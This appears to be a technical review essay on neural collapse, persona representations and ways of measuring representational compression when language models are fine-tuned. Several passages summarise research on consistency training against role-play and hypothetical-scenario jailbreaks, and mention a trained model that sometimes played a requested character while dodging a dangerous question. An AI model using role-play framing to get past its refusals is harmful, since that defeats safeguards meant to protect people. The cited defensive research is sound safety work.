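A context like "Once upon a time" has several possible next tokens with different probabilities, rather than one correct label. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) built their theory in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* on this fact. They merged all repetitions of a context in the training text into one example, labelled it with the observed frequencies of its next tokens, and applied the unconstrained features model to the resulting examples.

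The paper's main claim is that the representations of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens come to point in the same direction, even if those tokens occur with different frequencies. For example, if there are five tokens in the vocabulary and four contexts, and the same tokens can follow the first two contexts, the representations of those two should come to point in the same direction.

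| Context | Next tokens in the training text | Approximate cosine with the first context |
|---|---|---|
| "The egg is still" | soft 90%, runny 10% | 1 |
| "The yolk should be" | soft 30%, runny 70% | 1 |
| "The butter is now" | soft 50%, melted 50% | 0.17 |
| "The cook comes from" | Paris 50%, Rome 50% | −0.67 |

The cosines come from a shortcut that the researchers found to be a good approximation. For contexts j and k, with sets of possible next tokens S(j) and S(k) and a vocabulary of V tokens, the similarity before scaling is

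|S(j) ∩ S(k)| − |S(j)| |S(k)| / V

The first term counts the tokens the two sets share, and the second subtracts a correction for their sizes. Neither term uses the probabilities. The egg and the yolk share two tokens, which gives 2 − 4/5 = 1.2. Comparing any of these contexts with itself also gives 1.2, so the cosine between the egg and the yolk is 1. The egg and the butter share one token, which gives 0.2, so their cosine is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

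The reason lies in the cross-entropy loss. "Paris" never follows "The egg is still", so the model can always lower its loss a little by pushing the score of "Paris" further down. The gap between possible and impossible tokens therefore keeps growing. The gap between "soft" and "runny" stops growing once it gives the right odds. For the egg it settles at ln(90/10), or about 2.2, and for the yolk at ln(30/70), or about −0.85. In matrix form, the scores behave like

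L ≈ L_in + R · L_mm

where L_in stores the finite gaps among possible tokens, L_mm separates possible tokens from impossible ones, and R grows without limit as the penalty on long vectors approaches zero. L_mm depends only on which tokens are possible, and it eventually dominates.

This kind of alignment doesn't erase the difference between two contexts. Suppose the egg and yolk vectors share a component of length 10 and differ along another direction, where their values are 1 and −1. Their cosine is 0.98. If the shared component grows to 100, the cosine rises to 0.9998, but the vectors are as far apart as before. The final matrix can still give them different odds for "soft".

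The researchers confirmed the pattern in small transformers. They trained one with four layers on about 400 distinct five-word contexts from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 104 words, and another with 12 layers on 100 stories. Contexts with the same possible continuations aligned, as did some with only similar continuations, such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She".

These experiments are far from how language models are normally trained. The theory assumes that the hidden state has at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training continues until the loss reaches its lowest possible value. Contexts also have to repeat often enough to have more than one observed continuation. A passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice in the training data, so it usually has only one observed next token.

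If almost every context has a single label, the theory of neural collapse predicts that contexts with different next tokens will end up equally far apart, however similar their meanings. Language models nonetheless learn which contexts are alike. To find out how, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (*Structure Before Collapse*, 2026) trained transformers on artificial languages in which each input had exactly one correct next token.

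In the simplest language, each input consisted of a unique number, a shade and a type of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle", for which the correct output was "red circle". There were 800 inputs and eight outputs. Under the loss, "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star", but after 30 epochs, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar hidden states at the last layer. This structure then faded, and by 10,000 epochs the hidden states in the largest models had moved most of the way to equal spacing. The same rise and fall occurred in two languages with more grammar, although narrow models kept more of the shared structure in the most complex one.

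The arrangement by output was generally strongest near the end of the model, while similarities in colour or shape could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. This fits the idea that collapse grows with depth. But the models saw the same inputs thousands of times, while most pretraining uses new text throughout, and the researchers left open how their results apply to pretraining of that kind.

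### The answer to a task

Fine-tuning can meet several conditions that pretraining does not. When a model is fine-tuned on a multiple-choice task, for example, there are only a few labels, each question has one correct answer, and developers often repeat the same examples for several epochs.

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to improve a model's answers on MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. It uses a sample of 9,181 questions. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains up to five solved questions before the real one, and the weights don't change. In LoRA fine-tuning, the model is trained on a separate set of questions until its accuracy is similar to that of few-shot prompting with five examples.

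The researchers recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer, because the model predicts its answer letter from that token. They then ran a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of these vectors without labels. They used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the subjects and the answers. The index is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

With few-shot prompting, the early layers grouped questions by subject. The index reached 0.82 in Llama-3-8B with five examples, but stayed below 0.27 without any. At layer 4, in 75 of the 77 clusters, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. The prompts may explain part of this grouping. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so questions about the same subject would have followed nearly the same text.

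Fine-tuning changed the later layers instead. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, a few large clusters held more than 70% of the questions. In each of these clusters, more than 90% of the questions had the same answer letter. The index for answers rose sharply around the middle of the model, as the table shows.

| Model | Match with answers after fine-tuning | Match with answers in few-shot prompting |
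|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | about 0.25 | below 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | about 0.2 | below 0.05 |
| Llama-3-70B | about 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.40 |

The largest model formed answer clusters from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Doimo and colleagues suggest that clusters become more distinct as a model grows more accurate and confident. Fine-tuning can therefore produce answer clusters, but a capable model may form them without it.

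The answer clusters resemble the classes of an image classifier and appear in the later layers, as theory would suggest. But they don't amount to neural collapse, because the algorithm found dense groups, which can still contain plenty of variation. The researchers also estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the points vary locally. Near layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, it rose from about 14 before fine-tuning to 21 afterwards, so by this measure the hidden states varied in more ways.

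Most assistant training has no short list of answers, so it is less clear what the classes would be. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) applied the same clustering method to ten pretrained models and 100 fine-tuned versions of them. They trained each version on 1,000 examples from one of ten datasets, which covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. They then gave every model the same 9,974 prompts, drawn from all ten datasets.

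Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of clusters in the hidden states, which suggests compression because categories may be merging. But the intrinsic dimension rose in all but one of the model families, meaning that the hidden states varied in more ways, which suggests the opposite. The increase became clear from a relative depth of about 0.6.

Harada and colleagues also measured what share of each prompt's 300 nearest neighbours in the final layer of OLMo-7B came from the same dataset. After the model was trained on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, this share fell for every dataset except MathInstruct and another mathematics set. Fine-tuning on one kind of task can therefore make prompts unrelated to that task harder to tell apart. The team showed this for only one model, and its labels were the datasets' names, which the models never had to predict.

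*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports the largest changes near the end of a model. It compares the hidden states of OLMo2-32B before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score that equals 1 when their arrangements are identical. The score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The effective rank, another estimate of how many directions the hidden states use, varied across layers in a similar way in both versions. Late layers can therefore change more than early ones without a large drop in the number of directions they use.

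### How much variation remains within a class

Abrahao measured how the variation in language models' hidden states divides among the three definitions of a class. The study covered 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used hidden states from the second-to-last layer as the models processed Wikipedia articles.

Abrahao grouped hidden states by the token that came next, and then grouped the tokens into ten categories whose average hidden states were similar. The total variance splits exactly into three parts. If "egg" and "pot" belonged to a category of kitchen words, the parts would be:

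- **Context within a token:** the differences among all the hidden states that come before "egg".
- **Token identity within a category:** the differences between the average for "egg" and the average for "pot".
- **Category:** the differences between the average for kitchen words and the averages for other categories.

Complete collapse by next token would reduce the context part of the variance to zero. In 13 of the 14 models, the context part was 79 to 91% of the variance, token identity 4 to 13%, and categories 4 to 12%. In the other, GPT-2 XL, context was 69% and categories 28%. Abrahao treats this model as degenerate because its category averages lie almost on one line.

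Larger models did not consistently collapse further. The proportions also changed little when Abrahao included about 25,000 tokens instead of the 500 or so most common. Wu and Papyan's finding that classes tighten with scale therefore doesn't seem to extend to these larger models, though the two studies used different measures and training data.

The proportions did change during pretraining. In the Pythia models, the category part peaked at 15 to 21% within the first 512 training steps and later fell to about 6%. It then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six sizes examined. OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, went similarly from 20% to 8% and back up to 11%. In the artificial languages described above, the shared structure faded without recovering, so real pretraining seems to preserve some of it.

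### A lower bound on the variation

Abrahao argues that the model needs much of this variation to make predictions, so it isn't a sign of unfinished collapse. For example, a category might contain just two tokens, "soft" and "hard". A recipe may call for either kind of egg, so the right word depends on the earlier text. If every context leading to one of these words had the same hidden state, the model would have to give the same odds in all of them.

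Abrahao turned this into a lower bound. Let q(h) be the probability of "soft" when the hidden state is h and the next token is one of the two, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. The model computes q(h) by applying the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, to u·h plus a constant. Here u is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the final matrix, and R is an upper limit on its length. The spread D, which is the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, then satisfies

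D ≥ 16 q̄ (1 − q̄) I / R²

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the model's odds depend on the context, and it is zero if the odds never change.

The proof combines three inequalities:

I ≤ Var(q) / (q̄ (1 − q̄))

Var(q) ≤ Var(u·h) / 16

Var(u·h) ≤ R² D

The odds can carry information about the context only if q varies. Because the logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, q can vary only if u·h varies at least four times as much, and u·h can vary only if the hidden states do.

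For example, suppose the model gives "soft" a probability of 90% in half the contexts and 10% in the other half, and u has length 1. Then q̄ is 0.5, I is about 0.37, and the bound requires a spread of at least 1.47. The actual spread must be at least 4.8, because u·h has to lie about 2.2 above its midpoint in half the contexts and 2.2 below it in the others to produce these probabilities.

Abrahao tested the bound on 286 pairs of tokens in four models by measuring how much the difference between the two tokens' scores varied. The bound held for every pair, but the variation was typically 21 times the required minimum. The amount of information still predicted which pairs varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

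The bound is weaker than the title *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* suggests. It applies to the category as a whole, so it prevents "soft" and "hard" from merging when the context matters, but it still allows all the contexts that clearly call for "soft" to share one hidden state and all that clearly call for "hard" to share another. For the same reason, the answer clusters in the fine-tuned Llama models are compatible with the bound. The bound also falls as R grows, so a model with longer rows in its final matrix could satisfy it with less spread.

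The bound also doesn't explain why context accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance. Abrahao found that the distances between token averages within a category tracked the information I in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, but the variance among contexts of the same token showed no such relationship. Much of that variance may help with other predictions or serve no purpose that the study measured.

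Abrahao proved the bound only for a choice between two tokens. The version for larger categories is a conjecture, and its guarantee would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for a category of about 500 tokens. All 14 models were pretrained text predictors that had not been fine-tuned for chat. Fine-tuning could lower the bound. For example, if a company trained its cooking assistant to recommend soft eggs in every conversation, the choice would no longer depend on the context, so the quantity I would fall to zero and the bound would permit a complete collapse within that category.

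## The argument from neural collapse to merging personas

Suppose developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests whichever character it is playing. A pirate and a doctor should then give the same answer to such a request, so for the purposes of neural collapse they belong to one class, and training should pull their hidden states together. The general argument has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning rewards certain outputs.
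2. Training shrinks differences between hidden states that don't affect the rewarded output.
3. In much fine-tuning, the right output doesn't depend on the persona.
4. This shrinkage grows with depth.

If all four premises are true, fine-tuning merges persona representations in the later layers. The third premise holds for only some kinds of fine-tuning. Where it fails, the same theory predicts that persona representations stay separate.

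### Two personas and two requests

Suppose a model plays either a pirate (p = 1) or a doctor (p = −1), and gets either a dangerous request (r = 1) or a harmless one (r = −1). Before fine-tuning, its hidden state at some layer is h = (r, p), so the four combinations are the corners of a square.

Developers then train the model to refuse the dangerous request and help with the harmless one, in the same words for both personas. This creates two classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and persona varies within each class. If training shrinks p from ±1 to ±0.1, the variance due to persona falls from 1 to 0.01. The cosine similarity between the pirate's and the doctor's representations of the same request rises from 0 to 0.98.

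The shrinkage may make a probe for persona less accurate, depending on whether the scatter within each persona shrinks too. Suppose other influences scatter the hidden states along the persona direction with a standard deviation of 0.2. At first each persona lies five standard deviations from the midpoint, and a probe is almost always right. If the scatter stays the same after the shrinkage, each persona lies half a standard deviation from the midpoint, and the probe is right about 69% of the time. If training shrinks the scatter by the same factor as the gap, the probe works as well as before, much as Yang and colleagues could still separate airplanes from dogs.

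The ratio NC1 would not show the merger, because the class means here differ only in r. Without the scatter, NC1 is zero before and after training, while the simpler ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) falls from 1 to 0.01.

Now suppose that all four combinations need different answers. There are four classes, and a simplex with four corners is a tetrahedron. One way to write it is

h = (r, p, rp)

which gives the corners (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Every pair has a cosine of −1/3, as a simplex requires. The average pirate lies at (0, 1, 0) and the average doctor at (0, −1, 0), exactly as far apart as the averages for the two requests. Persona remains as visible as the request, however far the collapse goes.

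### Answers are not labels

Ordinary fine-tuning computes its loss from the model's output, so the first premise is close to true by definition. But an answer consists of many tokens, and a persona can affect some of them without changing the decision to help or refuse. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist prompts that use role-play and other tricks to obtain dangerous information. Afterwards, the model sometimes refused flatly and sometimes played the requested character while dodging the question.

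The argument still holds if applied to each token separately. Persona is irrelevant where the pirate and the doctor should produce the same next token, but not where the pirate should say "matey". The conclusion is then narrower, because personas might merge at some positions in an answer and stay distinct at others.

### Whether irrelevant differences shrink

The second premise is the weakest. The loss affects a hidden state h only through the final matrix. Its gradient, which tells training how to change h, is

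∂loss/∂h = Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ) wₖ

where qₖ is the probability the model gives token k, yₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and wₖ is the token's row in the final matrix. If no row has a component along the persona direction, the loss neither shrinks nor enlarges the difference between personas at that layer. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, show for a small network that weight decay is what removes such unused components. A language model has so many tokens that the rows probably cover every direction to some extent, but then the loss could push the personas either way.

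Fine-tuning often omits weight decay. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, sets it to zero when comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA. When developers do apply weight decay to LoRA, it can work against merging. It shrinks only the learned correction BA, not the frozen weights, so it pulls the model back toward its original state, in which the personas were distinct.

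Experiments on image networks provide some support for the premise. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures in which shape, colour and texture varied independently, and trained networks to recognise one of the three. This resembles the first version of the example above, with colour in place of persona. Linear probes recovered the irrelevant features less accurately from the trained networks than from an untrained one, but still better than chance. The networks were trained from scratch for 90 epochs with weight decay.

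The most direct evidence from language models goes against this argument. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to answer multiple-choice questions the same way whether or not the user suggested a wrong answer, using a loss computed only on the output. During training, the answers became more consistent, but the hidden states for the two versions of a prompt moved further apart. This may be because the model learned to recognise and disregard the misleading hint, which requires hidden states that differ depending on whether the hint is present.

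A defender of the premise could reply that this distance depends on the length of the vectors and averages over all layers, so it could rise even while representations in the later layers merged in relative terms. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, make the point about length less convincing, because one of their measures is the cosine distance between states inside the perceptrons, which doesn't depend on length. Training on outputs reduced their internal measures much less than training on internal states did. They conclude that training on outputs leaves internal representations "to drift freely".

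Behaviour is also a poor guide to internal variety. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* set out to repair the narrowness of a chat model's advice. Yet the model's answers matched the vectors of about 32 characters, compared with about 15 for answers written by people, after adjusting for how often each match occurred.

### When the right answer depends on the persona

Refusal training fits the third premise well. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs 100 harmful requests with rewritten versions that use role-play, hypothetical scenarios or similar devices, and trains the model to give both versions the same refusal.

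Gautam and colleagues went further and trained a model not to adopt a persona. A list of harmless biographical facts about Hitler can lead a model to answer as Hitler. They trained Gemma-3-27B on 200 prompts containing such facts, with the model's own ordinary answers as targets, mixed with 200 general instructions. After training, the model no longer adopted any of the 44 personas they tested, 43 of which had not been used in training. Merged personas could explain this result, but the model may also have kept them distinct internally and stopped acting on them.

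Role-play training has the opposite aim. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives extra weight to tokens that draw on a character's profile, such as a mention of a scar on the character's nose. *HyCoRA* (2025) describes LoRA modules with one half shared by all characters and the other specific to each, plus a loss that trains the system to distinguish characters. In both methods, the right answer depends on the character, so an answer that suits a doctor would be wrong for a pirate.

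The third premise is only that much fine-tuning ignores persona, so these methods don't refute it. They do mean that the outcome for a general assistant depends on its mix of training data. One model could even merge its personas on dangerous requests but keep them apart on other requests. *Personality Vector* (2025) offers some evidence that fine-tuning can be this selective. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show particular personality traits changed its hidden states on a personality questionnaire but made no significant difference on mathematics problems.

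### Whether the effect grows with depth

On the questionnaire in *Personality Vector*, the cosine similarity between the original model's hidden states and those of its fine-tuned versions fell steadily from the earlier layers to the later ones. Fine-tuning therefore changed the later layers more, as the fourth premise requires, but this doesn't show that personas merged, because the change could just as easily have separated them.

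Other measurements seem to contradict the premise. Danilov and colleagues found that personas in Gemma-3-4B become more distinct from the default assistant across the layers, as the model adds features for being in character and features specific to each persona. In *ORPP* (2025), difficult science questions with and without a role-playing prompt formed separate clusters by the middle layers, then partly merged in the deepest ones. That evidence comes from a t-SNE plot, which keeps nearby points together in two dimensions but distorts larger distances.

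Both of these studies compare layers within one model, while the premise concerns what fine-tuning changes. Suppose the distance between the pirate and doctor personas is 2 at an early layer and 6 at a late one, and fine-tuning reduces these to 1.9 and 4. The personas are still further apart in the late layer, even though the distance there shrank by a third, compared with a twentieth in the early layer. Testing the premise requires measuring the same layer before and after fine-tuning. Hermann and Lampinen's finding that irrelevant features became harder to recover in later layers is also weak support, because untrained networks showed the same pattern.

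The image studies don't settle where the shrinkage should occur either. Parker and colleagues found it mostly in the earlier layers, and the 2025 theorem by Súkeník and colleagues covers only the end of a very deep network. Persona information may also persist in a language model's late layers, because choosing words like "matey" depends on it.

### A task whose classes form a circle

Even when personas count as separate classes, they may not spread out evenly. Tan and colleagues studied networks that learn addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around at 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. There are 97 possible answers, so neural collapse predicts a simplex in 96 dimensions. The networks instead arranged both their input vectors and the rows of their classifier around a circle, which needs only two dimensions.

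Neighbouring answers on the circle are less than 4 degrees apart, compared with almost 91 degrees in the simplex, so the circle is slightly worse at separating classes. For vectors of length 1, Tan and colleagues estimate that the circle raises the cross-entropy loss by about 0.24.

But the circle is much cheaper under weight decay. When a network builds its classifier as a product of two matrices, penalizing their squared weights amounts to penalizing the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly it uses each direction. The circle has two singular values of about 7, which add up to 13.9. The simplex has 96 values of about 1, which add up to 96.5. The circle therefore has the lower total cost once the penalty strength exceeds

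0.236 / (96.5 − 13.9) ≈ 0.0029

With more classes, the circle's disadvantage in the loss stays roughly constant while its advantage under the penalty grows, so an even weaker penalty is enough to favor the circle. The calculation compares only two arrangements, but the circles in the trained networks show that a task's structure can override the tendency toward a simplex.

Tan and colleagues consider the simplex the right benchmark when classes are unrelated and training doesn't strongly favour using few directions. Personas are related, since a doctor has more in common with a nurse than with a pirate. If the pirate's answer were just the doctor's answer with some nautical words added, the original square would be enough to represent the four combinations with persona still fully visible, and the model wouldn't need the tetrahedron's third coordinate.

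Unrelated classes can also fail to form a simplex. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) extended the unconstrained features model to several layers. It proved that with more than two layers and more than two classes, full collapse is generally no longer optimal, because weight decay favours arrangements with fewer dimensions than a simplex.

### How far fine-tuning is from collapse

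Classifiers collapsed after hundreds of passes through their training data, and fine-tuning is usually much shorter. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) trained its 7-billion-parameter instruction model with two passes over about 2.2 million example answers, then one pass over about 260,000 preference comparisons. Irpan and colleagues made a single pass when training on outputs. Small data sets can get more passes, and *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* used 30 for a sonnet-writing task. But extra passes may not be enough, since Hill and colleagues saw no collapse in their fine-tuned BERT models even with extended training.

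Fine-tuning may also leave most of the existing arrangement in place. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports very high cosine similarity between hidden states before and after fine-tuning. But when Chopra broke those states into recurring features, the features differed considerably, so the cosine similarity understates the change.

Although LoRA corrections have low rank, even a rank-1 correction can in principle shrink one direction to a tenth of its size, which is enough for the two-persona example. Real personas span more directions. Malik and ElSherief removed 26 to 36 directions from a Qwen model, which is more than a single rank-16 correction could cancel, though corrections in several layers could add up.

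Merging doesn't require complete collapse either. The tunnels that Masarczyk and colleagues found in image networks formed very early in training. But those networks started from random weights, whereas a short fine-tuning run would have to undo the elaborate arrangement that a pretrained language model already has.

### Four predictions

The argument leads to four predictions that researchers can test by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

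**Refusal training should merge personas.** The distance between persona vectors should fall relative to the other variation in the hidden states, most clearly on requests the model learns to refuse. The same should happen after any training in which the answers don't depend on persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that persona variation in Qwen3-235B occupied fewer dimensions after harmful fine-tuning than after a benign control. If the answers didn't depend on persona in either data set, the four premises alone can't explain that difference.

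When role-play training requires each character to give its own answers, the distance between persona vectors should hold steady or grow relative to the spread within each persona. If refusal training had the same effect as role-play training, the cause would have to be something other than whether the answer depends on the persona.

**The effect is strongest in late layers.** The relative change at each layer should increase toward the end of the model. A change that peaks in the middle layers would count against the fourth premise, even if the personas did merge.

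**Persona means become evenly spaced.** This applies to role-play training, since merged personas have no spacing to speak of. Suppose there are P personas and R requests, and each combination is its own class. If all PR classes form a simplex of vectors with length 1, the average vector for a persona has squared length (P − 1)/(PR − 1), and the product of two such averages is −1/(PR − 1). Their cosine is therefore

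−1/(P − 1)

which is what a simplex of the personas alone would give. For 275 characters it is about −0.004, and every pair should have it, including the doctor and the nurse.

The last prediction is the least likely to hold, and the circle is only one reason. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained image networks more than 3,900 times for *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* and found that collapse depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Full collapse required adding weight decay to the gradient, as the optimizer Adam does. AdamW, a common choice for language models, shrinks the weights in a separate step. In one representative comparison, the spread within classes fell by 97% under AdamW and by more than 99% under Adam, but the departure from even spacing fell by only 32% under AdamW, half as much as under Adam. Personas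 that share a class could therefore merge under AdamW even if personas in different classes never became evenly spaced.

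## How to measure compression of representations

Testing these predictions requires measuring how varied a model's persona representations are before and after fine-tuning. "Compression" can mean a drop in any of several measures of variety, and one measure can fall while another rises.

### What fine-tuning can change

Suppose a researcher has computed persona vectors for a pirate, a doctor and four other characters at one layer. Fine-tuning could change:

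- the spread within a persona, which is how far the hidden states from the pirate's separate answers lie from the pirate's average
- the distances between the persona averages
- the number of directions along which those averages differ
- the position of the whole group, if fine-tuning adds the same vector to every persona
- the variety of the answers the model writes

If the pirate and the doctor merged, their average representations would move closer together, but the spread within each persona could stay the same. If each persona were its own class, neural collapse would instead reduce that spread and move the averages apart.

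Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, treat several such changes as separate kinds of collapse. A model might use fewer directions, have hidden states that point in more similar directions, separate different kinds of text less clearly, or make more confident predictions. They warn against relying on one combined index, because a stage of training can reduce the number of directions the model uses while making different kinds of text easier to separate.

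### Participation ratio

The participation ratio estimates how many directions carry the differences between personas. To compute it, a researcher subtracts the overall mean from the persona vectors and finds the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variance is equal along D directions and zero along all others, the result is D. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the result is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. This is less than 3 because the first direction carries two thirds of the variance.

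Six personas produce these eigenvalues if they form three opposite pairs along perpendicular directions. The pirate and the doctor might each lie √12 (about 3.5) from the overall mean, and the other four personas √3 (about 1.7). The table shows how some simple changes would affect them.

| Change | Average squared distance between personas | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 2 |
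| The same vector added to all six | 14.4 | 2 |
| All six vectors shrunk to a tenth | 0.144 | 2 |
| Pirate and doctor moved further apart, so the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 1 | 26.4 | 1.46 |
| Pirate and doctor moved closer, so the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1 | 7.2 | 3 |

Adding the same vector to every persona vector doesn't change the participation ratio, because subtracting the mean removes it. Multiplying every vector by c multiplies each eigenvalue by c², which multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c⁴, so the ratio again stays the same. The participation ratio therefore doesn't change when the distances between all the personas shrink by the same factor. It can also rise when two personas move closer together, or fall when they move apart, so researchers need to report those distances as well.

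Some researchers don't subtract the mean. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the versions with and without subtraction. If fine-tuning added the same vector, of length 10 and perpendicular to the existing differences, to all six personas, the value without subtraction would fall from 2 to 1.12. This would look like severe compression, although the personas would be as far apart as before.

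### Effective rank

Effective rank also estimates the number of directions, but it uses entropy. Each eigenvalue becomes a share of the total, p = λ/Σλ, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the effective rank is 2.38. The effective rank and the participation ratio agree when all eigenvalues are equal, and differ most when many directions each carry a little variance. If a larger set of personas has the same three eigenvalues and another 100 directions with a variance of 0.01 each, the participation ratio rises only to 2.7, but the effective rank rises to 6.1.

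The participation ratio and effective rank can also move in opposite directions. If fine-tuning removed those 100 weak directions and left eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2, the participation ratio would rise from 2.7 to 3 while the effective rank fell from 6.1 to 3. Liu and colleagues report both for this reason. Whether a measure rises or falls also depends on the training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), effective rank rose during some stages of post-training and fell during another.

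The effective rank of a model's weights is different from the effective rank of its hidden states. *GRRR* (2026) reports that post-training leaves the singular values of weight matrices almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behave differently. A matrix can keep its singular values while amplifying different inputs, so the hidden states could become less varied even if the singular values stay the same.

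### Why an average cosine can't show a simplex

In a simplex of K personas, every pair has a cosine of −1/(K−1), so an average cosine close to this value might seem to be evidence of one. Abrahao proved that it isn't. Let v(1), …, v(K) be persona vectors of equal length r, after subtraction of their mean. They add up to zero, so

0 = ‖Σ v(k)‖² = Kr² + Σ v(j)·v(k), with the last sum over all j ≠ k

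Σ v(j)·v(k) = −Kr²

average cosine = −Kr² / (K(K−1)r²) = −1/(K−1)

The last line divides by the number of ordered pairs, K(K−1), and by r² to turn each product into a cosine. The proof uses only the equal lengths and the subtraction of the mean, so the result holds for any arrangement with these properties, including one in an untrained network.

Abrahao made this mistake in an earlier version of the work. The average cosine between ten groups of tokens was about −0.10, close to the −0.111 of a simplex, but random groupings of the same tokens came at least as close.

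The spread of the cosines, unlike their average, distinguishes a simplex from other arrangements. If the three pairs of opposite personas were all equally long, the cosine would be −1 between opposite personas and 0 between any other two. The average over all 15 pairings would be −0.2, the same as in a simplex of six personas, but the standard deviation would be 0.4 instead of zero.

For equally long vectors, this standard deviation s also determines the participation ratio:

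1 / (participation ratio) = 1/(K−1) + s²(K−1)/K

The three opposite pairs have a participation ratio of 3, while a simplex of six personas has 5, the highest possible value.

### Other meanings of "collapse"

Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens by taking weighted averages. If a network did nothing else, their vectors would soon become identical, which researchers call rank collapse. *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that each layer of such a network roughly cubes the differences between tokens. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 would become 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two.

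Ordinary transformers avoid rank collapse mainly through skip connections, which add each layer's output to the existing hidden state. *Force without transmission* (2026) explains that if the skip connection is too weak, the tokens can converge, and training can't separate them again because the gradient that would sharpen attention vanishes. Rank collapse makes tokens within one text alike, while merging personas makes hidden states from different texts alike. A model could keep all the words of a pirate's answer distinct and still represent the pirate and the doctor in the same way.

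"Collapse" can also refer to hidden states that crowd into a narrow cone, so that any two point in nearly the same direction. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that the average cosine between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) argue in *Too Much in Common* that the hidden states don't form a narrow cone, and that a shift they all share accounts for much of the similarity. The higher cosine in the last layer may therefore not show that compression grows with depth. Adding the same vector of length 10 to each of the six personas from the table would raise their average cosine from −0.2 to 0.93 without changing the distances between them.

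A high average cosine is also a poor measure of how many directions the representations use. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. At the layers compared, 98% of the variance was spread over 3,477 directions in OPT-6.7B but only 2 in Qwen3-8B.

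Model collapse is a decline in quality that occurs when developers train models on text or images generated by earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. These include any increase in error, a loss of rare cases and a fall in variance toward zero. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled within five rounds of training and then levelled off. One team called this model collapse, and another disagreed because the error had stopped growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a significantly larger error than the same amount of natural data would produce. These definitions all concern a model's errors or outputs, so a model can meet them without any change in how it represents personas.

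### Layer and token position

Two studies of Llama 3 models show how much the choice of tokens matters. Chun and colleagues compared the last tokens of up to 483 sentences in nine languages and found that the participation ratio rose toward the middle layers and then fell. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) instead compared all the tokens within a text, using an entropy measure closely related to effective rank, and found very little variety in the middle layers.

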